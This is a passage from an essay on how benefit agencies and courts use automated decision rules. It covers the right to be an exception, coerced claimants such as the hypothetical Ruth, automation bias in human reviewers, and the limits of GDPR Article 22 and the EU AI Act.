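In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that anyone who applies a data-driven rule to a person should first take care to rule out that she is an exception to it, with more care where the possible harm is greater. This means considering how much the rule takes into account about her, how uncertain its result remains, and how badly the decision could hurt her. They do not require a human decision in every case.

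More information cannot remove all uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide, when a child is born, whether to confine her for life because she might commit murder. Even if the official had every fact available that day, too much would depend on what happened later. They also distinguish whether a decision respects the right they propose from whether it is correct. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would sometimes reach the correct sentence but would violate every defendant's right, while a careful decision-maker can respect the right and still make a mistake. A person also does not become an exception merely by claiming to be one.

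Their main legal example is *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case. North Carolina had made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a shop, where one of them killed the cashier. He maintained throughout his trial that one of the robbers had coerced him, and there was evidence that this man had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Once the jury had convicted him, the statute let nobody consider this in setting the sentence. The Supreme Court struck the statute down by five votes to four, holding that a court must be able to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing death.

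Cen and Raghavan trace the same principle through *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), another death penalty case, to *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), which ended automatic life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The principle has not spread much further. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an adult's mandatory life sentence for possessing cocaine, so an American claimant could hardly use *Woodson* to contest a benefit penalty. The reasoning in *Woodson* is still useful to her, because a rule can fail to account for a threat whether the penalty is death or a fine.

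The right to be an exception does not quite fit Ruth, because it mainly protects people for whom a prediction may be wrong. Her figures were false, and software that established this with certainty would have been correct. She needs to be exempted from the penalty. Cen and Raghavan come close to her problem when they explain that a model cannot distinguish two kinds of people if its data omit the fact that separates them. In that case, their test would require the office to look for the missing fact before punishing her, and to prove that it had looked carefully enough. At present, agencies can often defend a system by citing its average accuracy.

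### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules have advantages for people who are poor or frightened. Citron, who wants to keep discretion for extenuating circumstances, describes these advantages fairly. People know in advance what will happen to them, officials have to treat similar cases alike, and nobody gets a better result by being likeable.

American asylum cases show how much judges can differ when claims concern threats and documents are scarce. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges who heard similar cases. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 5 per cent. Nationally, about 46 per cent of applicants with a lawyer won asylum, compared with about 16 per cent of those without one. Lawyers may choose the stronger cases, which would explain some of that gap, but they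 probably also help clients tell their stories in a form that judges accept. Ruth would have no lawyer, so the judgment might depend more on how well she wrote her letter than on what her partner did.

A generous rule would avoid this. If the office imposed no penalty for a first overpayment below £500, a coerced claimant within the limit would not have to persuade anybody of the abuse, or even mention it. The Dutch proportional calculation protected families in much the same way.

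But Michigan's findings of fraud also came from fixed rules, as did the Dutch all-or-nothing debts. A rule protects only the people its writers had in mind, and writers who think mainly about fraudsters will produce a harsh one. Fixed rules can also move discretion to somebody less visible. Cen and Raghavan describe how mandatory sentences gave more power to American prosecutors, who decide in private what to charge. They also describe how juries refused to convict murderers who would automatically have been sentenced to death. In Woodson's case, one of the men who had gone into the shop avoided the death penalty by pleading guilty to lesser offences and testifying for the state, while the lookout was sentenced to death.

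Citron's partial answer to prejudice is software that lists the factors an official should consider and makes her record her reasons and the weight she gave each factor. An agency could then notice if one caseworker accepts 88 per cent of coercion claims and another accepts 5 per cent. This would not help a claimant who explains herself badly. The best arrangement is therefore probably a lenient rule for everyone, with officials allowed to reduce a penalty further but never increase it. Prejudice could still affect who gets the reduction, but nobody would be worse off than under the rule alone.

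### Software that looks for hardship

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 overpayments to consider, and threats lie behind 500 of them. A model flags files that show signs of coercion. It correctly flags 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 950 of the other 9,500. Officials then have 1,350 files to read closely instead of 10,000. At 20 minutes a file, that takes 450 hours instead of more than 3,300. A mistaken flag wastes only 20 minutes of an official's time, so flagging possible coercion is a much safer use of a model than accusing people of fraud.

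If the office automatically penalises everyone without a flag, the 100 coerced people whom the model misses may be worse off than before, because an official could treat the missing flag as evidence that they had no excuse. The rule that software must never impose a penalty alone prevents this, but it also uses up much of the time saved. Someone must at least skim the other 8,650 files, or the office must give up the penalties, which would be reasonable for small sums.

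Models also detect duress more easily in some people's accounts than in others'. Their verdict can change when the same story is told differently, so they might not flag a claimant who writes "he was there when I did the form". A model can find only what is in the file. Asking every claimant directly whether anyone had threatened her or told her what to enter would be simpler and less intrusive than searching her bank payments for signs of a violent home. The model could then help with the answers.

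### False claims and the proof to ask for

An official's impression of honesty is hardly better than guessing, though many people believe that an experienced official can tell who is lying. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review covered more than 24,000 people who had judged, without special training or aids, whether others were telling the truth. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. An interview may have other merits, but the office still needs either outside evidence or a good reason to do without it.

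Suppose 1,000 people ask the office to cancel a penalty, saying that someone forced them to lie, and 200 of them are making it up. The office could require a letter from a doctor, a support worker or the police. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the people who were really coerced can get a letter, and 10 per cent of the false claimants can obtain or forge one.

If the office believes all 1,000 claims, it excuses 200 liars. If it requires the letter, it excuses only 20 liars but penalises 320 of the 800 people who were coerced. If penalising a victim is three times as bad as excusing a liar, the letter's harm is 960 units and its benefit, from stopping 180 liars, is 180, so the office should not ask for it. If 800 of the 1,000 claims were false, the letter would stop 720 liars and penalise 80 victims. The harm would be 240 and the benefit 720, so the office should then ask for it.

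The two sides balance when 0.9 × the share of false claims × the harm of excusing a liar equals 0.4 × the share of true claims × the harm of punishing a victim. The table gives the balance point for different judgments of those harms.

| Punishing a victim, compared with excusing a liar | Require the letter if false claims exceed |
|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 82% |
| Three times as bad | 57% |
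| Equally bad | 31% |
| One-tenth as bad | 4% |

The first row matches the maxim about ten guilty people and one innocent. The last row might fit a closed account, if wrongly returning an account to someone who shares abuse images is ten times as bad as keeping an innocent parent locked out. A platform could then reasonably demand a clinic's confirmation even if only 1 claim in 20 were false. But a benefits office that knew most claims were true should accept a claimant's word, as Australian officials normally should.

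The balance also depends on how many victims can get the letter, because a document that few of them can get is a poor test of honesty, however hard it is to forge. If controlling partners leave only 30 per cent of victims with any record of the abuse, the figure in the second row rises from 57 to 70 per cent.

Nobody knows what share of claims are false, and the share would probably rise once people learned that the office accepted claims without evidence. The office could estimate it by investigating a small random sample of accepted claims. If the false share rose from 20 to 60 per cent, an office that accepted the second row would have grounds to start asking for letters. Without a sample, it would rely on officials' impressions of how often people lie.

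### The cost of proving abuse

That calculation counts no harm to people who can get the letter, but asking a doctor to record a partner's violence can be frightening, and dangerous if the partner finds out. The fear and danger are no smaller when the debt is small, so Ruth might well decide to pay a £50 penalty rather than tell anyone. An office that demands the same evidence for every sum will therefore collect small penalties from the people with most to fear, and may take their silence as an admission.

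How the office contacts her matters as much as what it asks. Her partner may read a request for proof of domestic abuse if the office posts it to the home they share or sends it to an online account whose password he knows. The office should ask how she can safely be reached before it writes anything about the abuse, use evidence that another agency already holds if she agrees, and restrict who can see that evidence. The computer questionnaires that encouraged disclosure in Hussain and colleagues' review would not help if her partner monitors the laptop she uses.

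Better still, the office could stop asking Ruth for the figure her partner dictated. *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) describes an Estonian law that forbids public bodies to request information already stored in a database connected to the state's main digital system. If the office took Ruth's monthly earnings from the tax authority, her partner could not make her enter a false figure, and she would not need an excuse. This works only if the record covers the right period, which the annual incomes used in Robodebt did not.

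### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Putting a person in charge achieves little if she simply confirms the software's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students had to respond to events in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid caught 97 per cent of the events that mattered, while those with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out.

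Huq could fairly write in 2020 that there was no strong evidence that people defer to machine learning systems even when the systems are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues published such evidence in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The radiologists could at least check the suggestion against the scan, whereas a caseworker who sees only a flag and two income figures has no evidence with which to correct the machine.

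Deference isn't inevitable, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier. The results don't show that participants resisted bad advice, since they might have deferred to the expert too.

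Michigan's cases with a human in the loop had a 44 per cent error rate, which Ranchordás attributes to staff trusting the system. But those staff had to apply the same logic trees as the software, so many may have doubted a finding but had no power to change it, a problem that training cannot solve.

For reviewers who do have the power, Citron recommends an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each automated result, training about automation bias, and a written explanation of how far the reviewer relied on the machine. She cites studies in which trained people checked a system's suggestions more carefully. An office could also have the caseworker read Ruth's letter and write down a provisional view before seeing the flag. It could occasionally slip in a case with a flag that managers know to be wrong, since a reviewer who confirms most of these flags is not checking them.

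### Forgiving honest mistakes

Ranchordás thinks public authorities should listen to people and, in some circumstances, forgive them. She defines empathy as understanding a situation from several perspectives, which an official can do without sharing anyone's feelings. When severe illness or extreme poverty explains why someone could not act better, she thinks the authority should consider accepting a late reply, allowing more time for evidence or holding another hearing. The authority could also have to prove what its software detected, instead of making the person disprove it. She cites a 2020 Dutch ruling that excused people for missing a deadline because a website had published notice of a building permit under an inconspicuous "Other Information" tab.

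She does not want this to create regular exceptions or destroy the efficiency of automation. Those limits are hard to reconcile with helping the vulnerable people she has in mind, because deciding which illness excuses which delay takes an official's time, and a duty that rarely applied would miss many of them. Giving everyone who asks extra time would take less time to administer and would reach more of them.

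France made part of this idea law in August 2018, as what politicians called a "right to make a mistake". Someone who misunderstands a rule or gives wrong information for the first time can avoid a penalty by correcting the error, either unprompted or when the authority asks her to. The authority can still punish fraud and bad faith, but it has to prove them. The law has exceptions, such as for public health and safety, and people must still pay any money they owe.

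This law protects people like Theresa Martin, the Michigan worker who divided her fortnightly pay by two. Under a similar rule, she could have corrected her weekly figures without paying a penalty and without having to prove hardship or win anyone's sympathy. The law would help Ruth much less, because it defines bad faith as deliberately breaking a rule, and she typed a figure she knew to be false every month for a year. Her reasons would not matter, just as they would not have under Australia's old waiver rule. A country that forgives mistakes still needs a separate reform to excuse coercion.

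### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Many benefit decisions would fall under this exception. The GDPR does not cover the work of police and criminal courts, which a separate directive governs.

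On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, which the word "solely" seems to allow. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have been fully answerable to her, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

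The more closely a human follows a score, the stronger the argument that the score is the decision and that Article 22 applies. In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court rejected Uber's claim that staff, not software, had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply if an official approved every fraud flag within seconds.

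In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list when automated decisions are allowed and to make the contract exception easier to use. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with Parliament. Until the two sides agree on a new text, the 2018 rules continue to apply.

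The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many of the systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, that employers use to evaluate workers, and that judges use to help them apply the law to facts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override the results. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

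None of those duties applies yet. Those for systems in areas such as benefits, work and justice start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to the changes in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

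The delay matters less for some of the worst systems in these cases, because the AI Act would probably not have covered them. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's averaging. Article 22, however, applies to automated processing of any kind.

Neither law obliges a system, or the person who reviews it, to give weight to someone's reasons. Article 22 comes closest, because a right to express a point of view would be pointless if nobody had to consider it. The AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously harms them. But whether a threat counts as an excuse depends on the benefits law, criminal law or contract that governs the decision. A trained official in an EU country could read Ruth's letter carefully, let the decision stand, and correctly tell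 her that the statute makes no exception for threats.
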